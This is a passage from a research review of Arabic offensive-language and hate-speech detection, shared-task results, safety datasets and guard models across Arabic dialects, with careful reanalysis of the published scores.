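The ratings do not cover whether the dialects are authentic, and there is reason to doubt that they are. For a post that calls a woman shallow, GPT-5's Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian versions are the same MSA sentence, roughly "your behaviour is superficial and disappointing". El-Haj also compared the vocabulary of the rewrites with real dialect text. Gemini's versions were closest to the intended dialect, but GPT-5's Gulf and Levantine versions were closest to Egyptian.

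Formal wording seems to soften the message. Three sentiment classifiers rated 72% to 75% of the original posts negative, compared with 49% to 60% of the MSA rewrites and 65% to 74% of the dialect rewrites. Some of the difference may arise because the classifiers treat formal Arabic as neutral. But GPT-5's MSA versions were the shortest, and the raters found that they lost the meaning most often.

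Some hateful messages have no civil version. In one printed example, GPT-5 rewrites an insult against atheists as a claim that atheists think superficially. The prejudice remains because the instructions required the model to keep the author's target and stance. El-Haj also warns that detoxification could weaken legitimate political criticism or remove evidence of abuse.

### Insults and harmful requests

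A label on a post shows whether its words insult or demean someone, but a label on a request to a chatbot has to reflect what could happen if the chatbot complied. A polite request for help with fraud is harmful without being offensive. A request can also be harmless but contain offensive words, as when someone pastes an abusive message in Lebanese Arabic and asks how to report the sender.

Only about one in eight prompts in SalamahBench concern hate. Collections of abusive posts have little bearing on most of the others, such as those about weapons, fraud or copyright. They also cannot be used to measure H or B, because the posts do not ask a model to do anything. The same post rarely exists in more than one variety, so these collections do not show how dialect changes a model's behaviour.

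These datasets are better suited to checking existing text. A developer could use them to train or test a filter for user posts or chatbot output. They could also be used to test whether a guard model recognizes insults in Tunisian or Levantine, though a detector that works in one dialect may not work in another. Native speakers could turn real posts into requests, such as asking a model to explain an insult or write similar ones, but someone would still have to label those requests and write suitable answers.

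AraDetox has each civil message in four varieties, so a developer could use it to check whether a filter wrongly flags the Egyptian version more often than the MSA one. The developer would first need to remove rewrites that are still offensive and have native speakers check the dialects. AraDetox can't be used to test whether a filter misses more abuse in dialect, because each abusive original exists in only one form. El-Haj has not yet tested whether training on the rewrites improves a model.

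### Where data is missing

The Iraqi, Libyan, Sudanese and Yemeni dialects have the least data. None of the datasets described here is devoted to any of them, and having Iraqi and Libyan annotators for the YouTube comments doesn't make up for that. Bergman and Diab found experts to label Facebook posts from all four countries, so a lack of qualified people doesn't seem to be the cause.

Moroccan and Algerian Arabic have their own datasets, but none of the ten datasets that AraDetox draws on is devoted to either dialect. AraDetox includes Tunisian posts and has civil rewrites of them in Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian Arabic, but not in Tunisian or any other Maghrebi dialect.

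Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin script, is another gap. L-HSAB and T-HSAB exclude text that isn't in Arabic script, and Mulki and Ghanem discarded tweets that mixed the two scripts. Bergman and Diab also used only posts in Arabic script. A detector trained on these datasets may therefore have had no examples of the way some of its users write.

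## What have the shared tasks shown?

The five shared tasks described here showed that programs can find most of the offensive posts in a mix of Arabic varieties, but are worse at detecting hate speech and much worse at identifying its type. The tasks show very little about individual dialects because none of the organisers published separate scores for each dialect.

In a shared task, several teams work on the same problem with the same data. The organisers release labelled training posts, and usually a smaller development set for comparing versions of a system. They then give every team the same test posts, keep the labels to themselves, and collect each team's predictions.

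The table gives the best macro-F1 for each Arabic task and, where it can be calculated from the published counts, the score for giving every post the most common label. The table omits the 0.952 reported for hate speech in OSACT4 because it cannot be a macro-F1.

| Task | Posts | Harmful | Entrants | Best macro-F1 | Most common label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval 2020: offensive | 10,000 | 20% | 53 | 0.902 | 0.444 |
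| OSACT4 (2020): offensive | The same 10,000 | 20% | 14 | 0.905 | 0.444 |
| OSACT4: hate | The same 10,000 | 5% | 13 | 0.823 | 0.487 |
| ArMI (2021): misogyny | 9,833 | 61% | 6 | 0.914 | 0.379 |
| ArMI: type of misogyny | 9,833 | 61% | 5 | 0.665 | 0.070 |
| OSACT5 (2022): offensive | 12,698 | 35% | 17 | 0.852 | 0.394 |
| OSACT5: hate | 12,698 | 11% | 12 | 0.831 | 0.472 |
| OSACT5: type of hate | 12,698 | 11% | 10 | 0.528 | 0.135 |
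| MAHED (2025): hate, hope or neither | 9,843 | 19% | 28 | 0.723 | 0.228 |
| MAHED: emotion, offence and hate | 8,515 | 29% | 11 | 0.578 | – |
| MAHED: hateful memes | 3,562 | – | 7 | 0.796 | – |

### One set of tweets, two competitions

*SemEval-2020 Task 12* (Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues, 2020) describes OffensEval 2020, a competition to identify offensive posts in five languages. Its Arabic track used the 10,000 tweets that Mubarak and colleagues had collected by searching for the particle *ya*. Teams trained their systems on 8,000 of these tweets and tested them on the other 2,000, of which 402 were offensive.

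The winning team used BERT, a language model that interprets each word using the words on both sides of it, and translated emojis into text. It scored 0.9017, and the runner-up scored 0.9016. Catching one more offensive tweet would have added about 0.0009, so the gap between the top two is too small to show which system was better. The third-place team trained on all five languages at once and scored 0.899, so a system built only for Arabic had no clear advantage.

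OSACT4, run at a workshop on Arabic language resources, used the same tweets and test set but added a separate contest for hate speech (Mubarak, Darwish and colleagues, 2020, *Overview of OSACT4 Arabic Offensive Language Detection Shared Task*). A QCRI team won the offensive language contest with a combination of neural networks and an older kind of classifier that uses short sequences of letters (Hassan, Samih and colleagues, 2020, *ALT Submission for OSACT Shared Task on Offensive Language Detection*). Four of the team's members had helped to build the dataset, and one of them, Hamdy Mubarak, also co-organised the task. These four may have known the data's quirks better than their rivals did.

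The best scores in the two competitions, 0.902 and 0.905, come from the same 2,000 tweets, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than two good results on separate collections would be.

### Why accuracy flatters a system

Only 101 of the 2,000 test tweets in OSACT4 are hate speech. A program that labels every tweet "not hate" gets the other 1,899 right, so its accuracy is 95.0% even though it finds no hate speech.

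The failure shows up in macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. For "not hate", the program's precision is 0.95 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.974. For "hate", it has no correct answers, so its F1 is 0. The macro-F1 is therefore 0.487. One of the submitted runs had exactly that accuracy and macro-F1.

A system from a team at the American University of Beirut had an accuracy of 96.7% and a macro-F1 of 0.823. A program that labels every tweet as not hateful would score less than two percentage points lower on accuracy, but 0.34 lower on macro-F1. Judging from the published figures, the team's system caught about two-thirds of the hateful tweets.

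The official winner was Husain (2020), in *OSACT4 Shared Task on Offensive Language Detection*, with a reported score of 0.952. The score is probably an average weighted by class size, because the published recall and accuracy are both 95.9%, and recall weighted this way always equals accuracy. It can't be a macro-F1, because 95.9% accuracy means about 82 mistakes, and no arrangement of 82 mistakes on this test set gives a macro-F1 above about 0.85. A program that flags nothing would score 0.925 on the weighted average.

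If that explanation is right, Husain's macro-F1 was about 0.72, which would have placed eighth out of 13. Husain credits careful preparation of the text for a rise from 0.67 to 0.95, but the two scores aren't comparable because the 0.67 comes from the development set and looks like an ordinary macro-F1.

Husain's smaller experiments are more useful, particularly for dialect. On the development set, replacing a hand-picked list of dialect nouns with their MSA equivalents raised the score for offensive language from 0.79 to 0.82. Replacing animal names with the single word "animal" had the same effect. A cat is *otta* in Egyptian, *bisse* in Levantine and *qatwa* in Gulf, so a program trained on an insult in one dialect may otherwise fail to detect it in another. However, the development set has only 179 offensive tweets. Merging words can also destroy information. For example, Mubarak and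 colleagues note that Arabic speakers typically use "lion", "falcon" and "gazelle" as praise.

### Misogyny in three dialects and MSA

Mulki and Ghanem (2021) organised the first shared task on misogyny in Arabic, *ArMI at FIRE 2021*. They combined Let-Mi, their collection of Levantine replies to women journalists, with tweets in several varieties found through anti-women hashtags and the accounts of self-described misogynists. The resulting dataset covers MSA, Levantine, Egyptian and Gulf Arabic.

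The team UM6P-NLP won both parts of the task with MARBERT, a BERT-style model trained on Arabic tweets. Its system detected misogyny with 91.9% accuracy, and accuracy decided the ranking. Accuracy is less misleading here than for rare hate speech, because a program that labelled every tweet misogynistic would be right only 61% of the time.

Sorting tweets into seven types of misogyny, or none, was harder. UM6P-NLP's best run had a macro-F1 of 0.665 and an accuracy of 82.7%. Another of its runs had a higher accuracy, 83.3%, but a lower macro-F1, which depends heavily on rare types. Sexual harassment, for example, counts for one-eighth of the macro-F1 but has only 15 tweets in the test set.

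If the organisers included all 6,550 Let-Mi tweets, about 3,300 tweets came from other sources. Nearly nine in ten of those would be misogynistic, compared with about half of Let-Mi, so a program could score better by treating Gulf or Egyptian wording as a sign of misogyny. The test set would contain only about 80 harmless tweets from outside Let-Mi on which this mistake could show up.

The labels on the added tweets are also less reliable, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67, compared with 0.83 for Let-Mi. Mulki and Ghanem call the lower figure tentative but still describe the combined dataset as reliable, which seems generous for its Gulf and Egyptian parts.

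### Which kind of hate?

*Overview of OSACT5 Shared Task on Arabic Offensive Language and Hate Speech* (Mubarak, Al-Khalifa and Al-Thubaity, 2022) describes a task that used 12,698 tweets containing emojis that often accompany abuse. The tweets had not appeared in earlier competitions, but they date from 2016 and 2017, before those in OffensEval.

A team from Helwan University in Egypt had the best score for offensive language, 0.852, and the highest-ranked systems generally combined several Arabic language models. iCompass, a Tunisian company, won the hate speech contest with a macro-F1 of 0.831. The overview describes iCompass's recall of 0.801 as recall on hateful tweets, but it also lists a recall of 0.500 for a baseline that flags nothing, which would have zero recall on hateful tweets. The figures must therefore be averages over hateful and other tweets. Together with the accuracy of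 94.1%, they imply that iCompass caught only about 62% of the hateful tweets.

The organisers also asked teams to name the type of hate:

| Basis of the hate | Tweets in the whole dataset |
|---|---|
| Gender | 641 |
| Race, ethnicity or nationality | 366 |
| Ideology, including politics and sport | 190 |
| Social class | 101 |
| Religion | 38 |
| Disability | 3 |

iCompass won this part too, with a macro-F1 of 0.528. The average covers seven classes, including "not hate", so disability counts for one-seventh of the score even though the whole dataset has three examples. A system that was perfect on everything else but missed the disability tweets would score only 0.857. With classes this small, a ranking by macro-F1 can depend on one or two posts.

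*Fine-grained hate speech detection in Arabic using transformer-based models* has since reported a macro-F1 of 0.617 on the same labels, nine points above the 2022 winner. That may be a real improvement, but success on the disability category alone can raise the average by up to 14 points, so scores for each type of hate speech would be more informative.

### Hate, hope and memes

*MAHED Shared Task* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) set three problems. Teams had to classify posts as hate, hope or neither; label a post's emotion and decide whether it was offensive and, if so, hateful; and detect hateful memes from their text and images.

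The HTU team won the first problem with a score of 0.723 by combining three Arabic models, including one for dialect and one for MSA. NYUAD followed with 0.721, using a majority vote among a simpler classifier and versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini that it had trained further for the task. NYUAD won the other two problems.

Labelling emotion, offence and hate together was the hardest task. The best score was 0.578, and six of the 11 entrants scored below the organisers' trained baseline of 0.50. Only the leading systems showed the "consistent improvements over baselines" that Zaghouani and colleagues describe. NYUAD's winning system used three copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what the strongest current models could do.

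MAHED's scores are lower than those from 2020, but this doesn't show that detectors have got worse, because the posts and labels are different and distinguishing hope from hate is a different task from detecting insults.

### Old posts in new tests

Organisers have often built new tasks from existing data. OSACT4 took its tweets from OffensEval, and ArMI included Let-Mi. The emojis used to find OSACT5's tweets came partly from OffensEval's offensive examples, so OSACT5 may favour abuse that resembles OffensEval's. MAHED drew its text posts from three earlier collections, which it used for two of its problems.

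In 2026, El-Haj reused data from OSACT and Let-Mi for AraDetox. A developer who trains a filter on AraDetox and tests it on an older competition could therefore be testing it on posts from its training data. The same could happen with a large language model whose training data included the public labels. A high score would then partly reflect memorization.

### What an average hides from a Moroccan or Gulf user

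MAHED comes closest to reporting results for dialects. Zaghouani and colleagues write that systems often misclassified Gulf and Levantine expressions, and they mention gaps in dialect performance of "up to 34% in error cases". It is unclear what the 34% measures. If it is the share of errors that involved dialect, readers would also need the share of all posts that were in dialect to interpret it. If that share were also 34%, dialect would be no harder than MSA. The organisers sensibly recommend that future evaluations break down results by dialect.

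In the OffensEval data, only the offensive tweets have dialect labels. For each dialect, anyone with those labels and a system's predictions could calculate what share of the offensive tweets the system caught, but not how often it wrongly flagged harmless ones.

If Levantine and Maghrebi together have the same 14% share of offensive tweets in the test set as in the whole dataset, they account for about 56 of its 402. A program that missed all 56 and made no other mistakes would have a macro-F1 of about 0.95, higher than the winner's 0.90. A top-ranked system could therefore give Moroccan users no protection. Real systems probably catch some Moroccan abuse, particularly when it contains insults shared with MSA, but the overall score can't be used to tell how much. ArMI can't be used for this either, because the varieties its organisers list do not include Maghrebi.

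Gulf is better represented, with about 140 offensive tweets in the same test set. OSACT4's best system missed nearly 60 offensive tweets across all varieties, so it caught between about 59% and 100% of the Gulf ones, depending on how many of the missed tweets were in Gulf. Nobody has counted how many harmless Gulf tweets the system flagged, so its overall score of 0.905 doesn't show how often it wrongly flags Gulf users.

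## Do abuse detectors work across dialects?

Abuse detectors can work well in a dialect when their training data includes it. They appear to lose accuracy when it doesn't, but researchers have not measured how much of the loss comes from dialect alone. To do so, they could train one detector on MSA posts and another on, for example, Moroccan posts, then test both on the same Moroccan posts. The two training sets would need to be the same size, cover similar topics and follow the same labelling rules. There seems to be no published Arabic experiment of this kind for either abusive posts or harmful requests.

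### Training on one dialect and testing on another

The experiments closest to this question train a detector on one existing dataset and test it on another. *Transfer Learning Approach for Arabic Offensive Language Detection System* (2021) did this with BERT and several Arabic datasets of offensive posts, and found that the training carried over only to a limited extent, particularly for strongly dialectal comments. But a dissertation, *Arabic Offensive Language Detection in Social Media*, concludes that data from one dialect can contribute significantly to detection in another, though data from one platform doesn't help on another.

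These two results are compatible, since training data in the wrong dialect may be better than none but still much worse than data in the right one. The finding about platforms also makes any drop in performance across dialects harder to interpret. L-HSAB contains Levantine tweets and DziriOFN contains Algerian Facebook comments, so a detector trained on one could fail on the other because of differences in dialect, platform, topics or labelling rules.

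*Content-Localization based Neural Machine Translation for Informal Dialectal Arabic* (2023) came closer to isolating the effect of dialect by using the same messages in both Gulf and Levantine Arabic. It machine-translated Spanish posts labelled for hate into each dialect, then trained a classifier on each version. The classifiers correctly labelled 69% to 71% of the translated posts held back from training. On the real Levantine tweets in L-HSAB, the Gulf classifier was worse at detecting hate than it had been on Gulf text, and it missed some hateful tweets that the Levantine classifier caught.

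That suggests a real dialect effect, but part of the Gulf classifier's drop must come from switching from translated Spanish posts to real tweets. The tweets that only the Levantine classifier caught are better evidence of a dialect effect, though they are selected examples.

A thesis from the American University of Beirut, *Detecting Hate Speech Across Arabic Dialects*, trained detectors on six datasets in different dialects and tested them on three datasets left out of training. The best detector used AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT. Its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one, was 91% on a Levantine set, 93% on a Tunisian set and 85% on a mixed one.

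Those results are good, but they have two limits. A new dataset isn't necessarily in a new dialect, so some of the training posts may have been in the dialects tested. AUC also measures only how well a detector ranks abusive posts above other posts. A detector might rank Tunisian posts well but give them all lower scores than posts in other dialects. A single cut-off for every user would then miss a lot of Tunisian abuse.

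### What other languages suggest

Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), in *When Does Hate Transfer?*, trained a hate speech detector in each of 14 languages and tested every detector in all 14. Similarity between languages predicted how well a detector worked in a language it wasn't trained on better than any other factor they measured. A detector trained on Chinese had an F1 of 38 (out of 100) on Arabic posts, compared with 91 for one trained on Arabic. A detector trained on English scored 78 on French, compared with 94 for one trained on French. But a detector trained on Urdu scored 85 on Hindi, the same as one trained on Hindi.

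Urdu and Hindi are close enough in everyday speech to be a reasonable comparison for neighbouring Arabic dialects. Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic are much further apart, so English and French may be a better comparison for them.

The amount of training data matters too. Detectors trained on Arabic or Indonesian did better on Persian than the one trained on Persian, which had only about 2,000 training posts. But training on all 14 languages together lowered the Arabic score from 91 to 87, while training on a group of languages that had transferred well to one another raised it to 93. Developers of Arabic detectors might likewise do better to combine Moroccan data with Algerian and Tunisian than to pool every dialect, but Bokaei and colleagues didn't test this because they treat Arabic as a single language. It's also unclear which Arabic posts they used, since they credit a collection of religious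 hate tweets that has about 6,100 posts but list 15,014.

The same word can also mean different things in related varieties, a problem that mostly doesn't arise between unrelated languages. *The dialects gap* points out that a detector can learn the wrong meaning from datasets that mix dialects without labelling them. *From FusHa to Folk* (2026) examines transfer from MSA to individual dialects for sentiment, names and parts of speech, but not for abuse.

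### The claim that MSA filters miss dialect

In the introduction to ArabicDialectSafety, Zaghouani and colleagues state as fact that safety filters trained on MSA fail to detect harmful content in dialects. They cite *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Building Robust Offensive Language Detection* (Ouali, Raisi and colleagues, 2026), which did not test the claim. Ouali, Raisi and colleagues trained and tested their detectors on Moroccan Arabic, and none of the detectors learned about abuse from MSA examples. Their review of earlier work says only that most current models learn from formal Arabic and are therefore less effective in dialect.

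Ouali and colleagues merged two collections of Moroccan comments, OMCD and DarOLD, into a set of about 21,600. DarOLD includes comments in Latin letters, which many of the other datasets exclude. GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on these comments, was the best detector, with an F1 of 0.88. Falcon Arabic and ArabianGPT, two models built for Arabic, scored 0.81 and 0.80. DarijaBERT, a much smaller model built for Moroccan Arabic, scored about 0.86.

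The team then altered the test comments slightly to see whether the detectors still worked. Accuracy generally fell, and rewording a whole comment while keeping its meaning caused some of the largest losses. Further training on altered comments raised GPT-4o mini's F1 to 0.91. The rewording result suggests that the detectors relied on particular words. If so, they should also struggle when speakers of another dialect use different words for the same insult.

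So the claim is plausible, but it should distinguish between the text from which a model first learns Arabic and the labelled examples that teach it what counts as abuse. Ouali and colleagues name AraBERT as a model that learned mainly from formal Arabic. Yet in the Beirut thesis, AraBERT did well on Levantine and Tunisian once it had labelled examples from several dialects, so learning mainly from formal Arabic evidently doesn't prevent a model from working on dialects. The question that matters for safety filters is still open: how well does such a model work when the labelled examples are also in MSA?

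### Detectors trained on six varieties

Zaghouani and colleagues give the most detailed scores by dialect. They used 70% of their prompts for training, 10% for adjusting the detectors and 20% for testing, with the same mix of dialects and harm types in each part. Since the training data included all six varieties, the results show how well one detector can learn several varieties at once, but not whether training in MSA alone protects dialect speakers. Anyone with access to the dataset could test this by training a detector on only its 11,619 MSA prompts and testing it on the dialects.

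The best detector was MARBERTv2, a later version of the tweet-trained model that won the misogyny competition. It separated safe prompts from unsafe ones with a macro-F1 of 0.95. A far simpler model, which only counts words, word pairs and short sequences of letters, scored 0.93, so safe and unsafe prompts in this dataset must differ a good deal in vocabulary. The same people wrote the prompts used for training and testing, so detectors will probably do worse on real users' requests.

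Four general models (Fanar 9B, Jais 2 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B) did much worse, scoring between 0.70 and 0.74. Each had only 14 labelled examples in its prompt, while MARBERTv2 was trained on nearly 17,000. The comparison shows the value of labelled data more than any weakness of general models, and these four are too small to represent the best current systems.

Giving a detector the dialect label made little difference. MARBERTv2 scored 0.95 with or without it, and Llama did slightly worse with it. On the harder task of identifying the type of harm, the label raised MARBERTv2's score from 0.89 to 0.90. Zaghouani and colleagues conclude that dialect labels help when a model learns to use them in training, but a gain of 0.01 is weak evidence for that.

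### Does dialect explain the Moroccan drop?

Moroccan prompts make up about a tenth of the test set but account for roughly 60 of MARBERTv2's 143 mistakes in telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. This may be because Moroccan is the dialect farthest from MSA, but the dialects in this dataset also differ in their topics and in how many prompts are safe, which could also explain the errors.

The next table compares MARBERTv2's results with those of a simple rule, calculated from the published counts. The rule uses only a prompt's topic and dialect, and predicts the more common label for that combination.

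| Variety | Safe prompts | Correct from topic alone | MARBERTv2 correct | Macro-F1, safe or unsafe | Macro-F1, type of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSA | 16% | 84% | 98% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Syrian | 30% | 73% | 97% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Egyptian | 9% | 91% | 99% | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Palestinian | 25% | 100% | 98% | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Algerian | 20% | 100% | 96% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Moroccan | 27% | 76% | 87% | 0.85 | 0.69 |

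The high Algerian and Palestinian scores mean very little. In both dialects, every safe prompt is in the adult content category, which includes harmless questions about marriage, and every unsafe prompt is in some other category. A detector can therefore get a perfect score by recognising the topic alone. Algerian is the only other Maghrebi dialect in the dataset, so without a meaningful Algerian score, the results can't show whether Maghrebi dialects in general are harder for detectors.

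MARBERTv2 labelled 97% of the Syrian prompts correctly but only 87% of the Moroccan ones. Topics and safe prompts can't explain this gap, because the two dialects have similar shares of safe prompts and topic alone is slightly less helpful for labelling Syrian prompts.

Differences in training data might explain part of that gap. There are more than twice as many Syrian prompts as Moroccan ones, and the Syrian team, which also wrote the Palestinian and MSA prompts, supplied about three-quarters of the dataset. MARBERTv2 may have learned that team's standard for what counts as unsafe, and the Moroccan team may have used a different one. Having other Moroccans relabel the prompts that MARBERTv2 got wrong would be an easy way to check.

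Zaghouani and colleagues suggest that models are pretrained on too little Maghrebi text. *Evaluation of Arabic Large Language Models on Moroccan Dialect* gives some reason to doubt this. It compared 14 models on 11 Moroccan datasets, and MARBERTv2 had the highest average F1, at 83.5. DarijaBERT-mix, a model built for Moroccan, scored 83.4. If a lack of Moroccan text were MARBERTv2's main weakness, DarijaBERT-mix should have had a clearly higher average.

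The even lower Moroccan score for type of harm, 0.69, may partly result from how macro-F1 is calculated. It averages the scores for seven types of harm, but no Moroccan prompts are about adult content. If MARBERTv2 put even one Moroccan prompt in that category, common scoring software would give the category a zero. The average over the other six types would then be 0.69 × 7/6, or about 0.80, the same as the Algerian score. Accuracy on this task is also the same in both dialects, at 81%.

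Adult content is the easiest type to recognise, and MARBERTv2 identified 98.6% of it. It makes up 55% of the Egyptian prompts and a third of the MSA ones, which raises their scores. If the detection rate for adult content were the same in every dialect, accuracy on the remaining types would be about 90% in MSA and Egyptian, 88% in Syrian, 84% in Palestinian, 81% in Moroccan and 77% in Algerian. The Maghrebi dialects would still trail MSA by roughly ten points, about half the gap that the drop from 0.91 to 0.69 suggests. Dialect could plausibly explain the remaining gap, but so could differences between the people who wrote the prompts.

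### Commercial moderation in Moroccan

Large AI companies sell or give away moderation tools that developers can apply to users' posts. In *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model*, Assoudi (2025) compared a detector from Typica.ai, a company he founded, with three general systems on 630 comments in Moroccan Arabic, or Darija. Two of the general systems were moderation services from OpenAI and the French company Mistral. The third was Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, with a standard set of moderation instructions.

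The share of clean comments flagged in the table is calculated from the published scores.

| System | Toxic comments caught | Clean comments flagged | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typica.ai | 81% | 15% | 0.83 |
| OpenAI | 47% | 16% | 0.64 |
| Mistral | 47% | 16% | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 65% | 0.62 |

OpenAI's service, Mistral's service and Claude had almost the same macro-F1 but would affect Moroccan users very differently. OpenAI's and Mistral's services missed more than half of the toxic comments. Claude caught nearly all of them but also flagged about two-thirds of the clean ones, which would make it useless as an automatic filter.

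Assoudi found that the general systems mostly recognised open abuse but had trouble with sarcasm, idioms and indirect insults. The OpenAI and Mistral systems both missed a comment that contained no swear words but mocked someone's gender and cursed whoever had raised them.

Typica.ai's lead is less certain than the table suggests. The test comments come from OMCD and the company's own labelled data, so its detector was probably trained on a definition of toxicity close to the test's. The general services use their own categories, such as hate, harassment and violence, and a rude comment may fall outside all of them. Assoudi also doesn't rule out overlap between the test comments and the company's private training data. The comments have no MSA version, so the test can't show how much of the difficulty comes from dialect. It also doesn't cover Arabizi, because Assoudi removed Latin letters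 and dropped comments written mostly in them.

Still, a miss rate above 50% is too high for definitions alone to explain. The problem also looks fixable. Assoudi built the Typica.ai detector on DarijaBERT, which is small and free to adapt. GPT-4o mini reached an F1 of 0.88 after Ouali and colleagues trained it on Moroccan comments, some of them also from OMCD. The general services may have missed so much because they lacked Moroccan examples.

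In *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024) used translation and automatic rewriting to produce toxic text in 60 varieties from 10 language groups, then asked three general models to rate it. They checked whether each model's ratings were consistent across languages, were consistent across dialects of one language, and agreed with people's ratings. Assoudi notes that agreement with people was the weakest of the three, followed by consistency across dialects. A model can therefore rate the Egyptian and Moroccan versions of an insult alike and still be wrong about both. The ranking covers all the languages together, so it gives no error rate for any Arabic dialect.

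### Guard models for chatbots

FanarGuard is the guard model most deliberately designed for Arabic. It scores harmlessness and cultural fit from 1 to 5, and developers can choose a cut-off for each.

To build it, Fatehkia and colleagues collected English safety data from public sources and translated the data into Arabic with Google Translate, since a language model might have refused. For the cultural score, language models wrote about 22,000 questions on subjects such as divorce, inheritance and blasphemy. Other models answered them, sometimes under instructions to follow Arab norms and sometimes Western ones. The panel of models rated each exchange in one language, and the team copied the rating to the translation.

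Three annotators rated more than 200 translations for accuracy and fluency, but not dialect, and gave them an average of 4.5 out of 5. One serious error turned "euthanasia" into "medical abortion". Google Translate produces Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) by default, so the Arabic safety data must be almost entirely MSA. Fatehkia and colleagues publish no scores by dialect.

On five English safety tests and their Arabic translations, the 4-billion-parameter version of FanarGuard averaged an F1 of 0.83 in English and 0.82 in Arabic. The best version of PolyGuard scored 0.83 in Arabic. Filters made mainly for English did much worse in Arabic. WildGuard fell from 0.86 to 0.57, and MD-Judge from 0.85 to 0.29.

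Those two filters show that a good score in one language can be a poor predictor of performance in another. Dialects differ less from MSA than those languages differ from each other, so a drop that large is unlikely, but FanarGuard could still do substantially worse on dialect than its Arabic score suggests. Results can vary widely even between MSA tests. PolyGuard, for example, missed nearly all the unsafe answers in SalamahBench's human audit.

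FanarGuard's ratings of cultural fit differed from the average of three annotators by 0.79 points, while the annotators differed from the average of their two colleagues by 0.80. Fatehkia and colleagues describe this as better agreement than people have with one another. But an average of three people's ratings is more stable than an average of two, which makes it easier to match. On their other measure of agreement, which has a maximum of 1, the annotators scored 0.64 and FanarGuard 0.54. The three annotators were from Egypt and Sudan, so they could easily have missed a norm specific to Morocco or the Gulf.

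A guard's weakness in dialect would matter more when it screens users' requests than when it screens the model's answers. Chat models usually answer dialect questions in MSA, so a guard trained on MSA can still recognise many harmful answers. When it screens a request before the model replies, it has only the user's dialect text to judge. According to *Fanar 2.0*, FanarGuard screens both requests and answers.

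Qwen3Guard's developers claim broader coverage for their model, which is the judge in the main studies of dialect and refusals. They list 119 supported languages and dialects, including MSA, Egyptian, Levantine, Moroccan, Tunisian, Iraqi ("Mesopotamian"), the Najdi dialect of central Saudi Arabia and the Ta'izzi-Adeni dialect of Yemen. The list does not include Algerian, Libyan, Sudanese or the coastal Gulf dialects. A dialect's inclusion does not guarantee that the model is accurate in it.

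### Moderation on social media

Social media companies use both detectors and human reviewers, and both can misjudge posts because of dialect. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to examine how Facebook and Instagram had handled posts during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. In its 2022 report, BSR found that Arabic posts may not have gone to reviewers who understood the dialect. It also found that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate in Palestinian Arabic than in other dialects, because Palestinian is less common and because the classifiers learned from reviewers' past decisions, including their mistakes.

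BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, relative to the number of users. Dialect was one reason. Another was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew at the time, so it searched for violations in Arabic much more actively.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, found in *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (2024) that companies often expected Arabic-speaking moderators to handle posts from across the region, including posts in dialects they did not know well. In Bergman and Diab's experiment, Morocco-based annotators agreed with country experts most often on Moroccan posts, which suggests that knowing a dialect helps moderators judge posts written in it.

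In January 2025, Meta announced that its automated systems would focus on illegal content and serious violations, and that it would generally wait for a user's report before acting on less serious ones. Classifiers that misread a dialect should therefore wrongly remove fewer posts as ordinary insults or harassment. But more abuse also stays up until someone reports it, and it becomes more important that the person reviewing the report understands the dialect. Meta's public enforcement reports don't break down errors by Arabic dialect, so outsiders can't tell whether Palestinian or Moroccan users have fared better since BSR's review.
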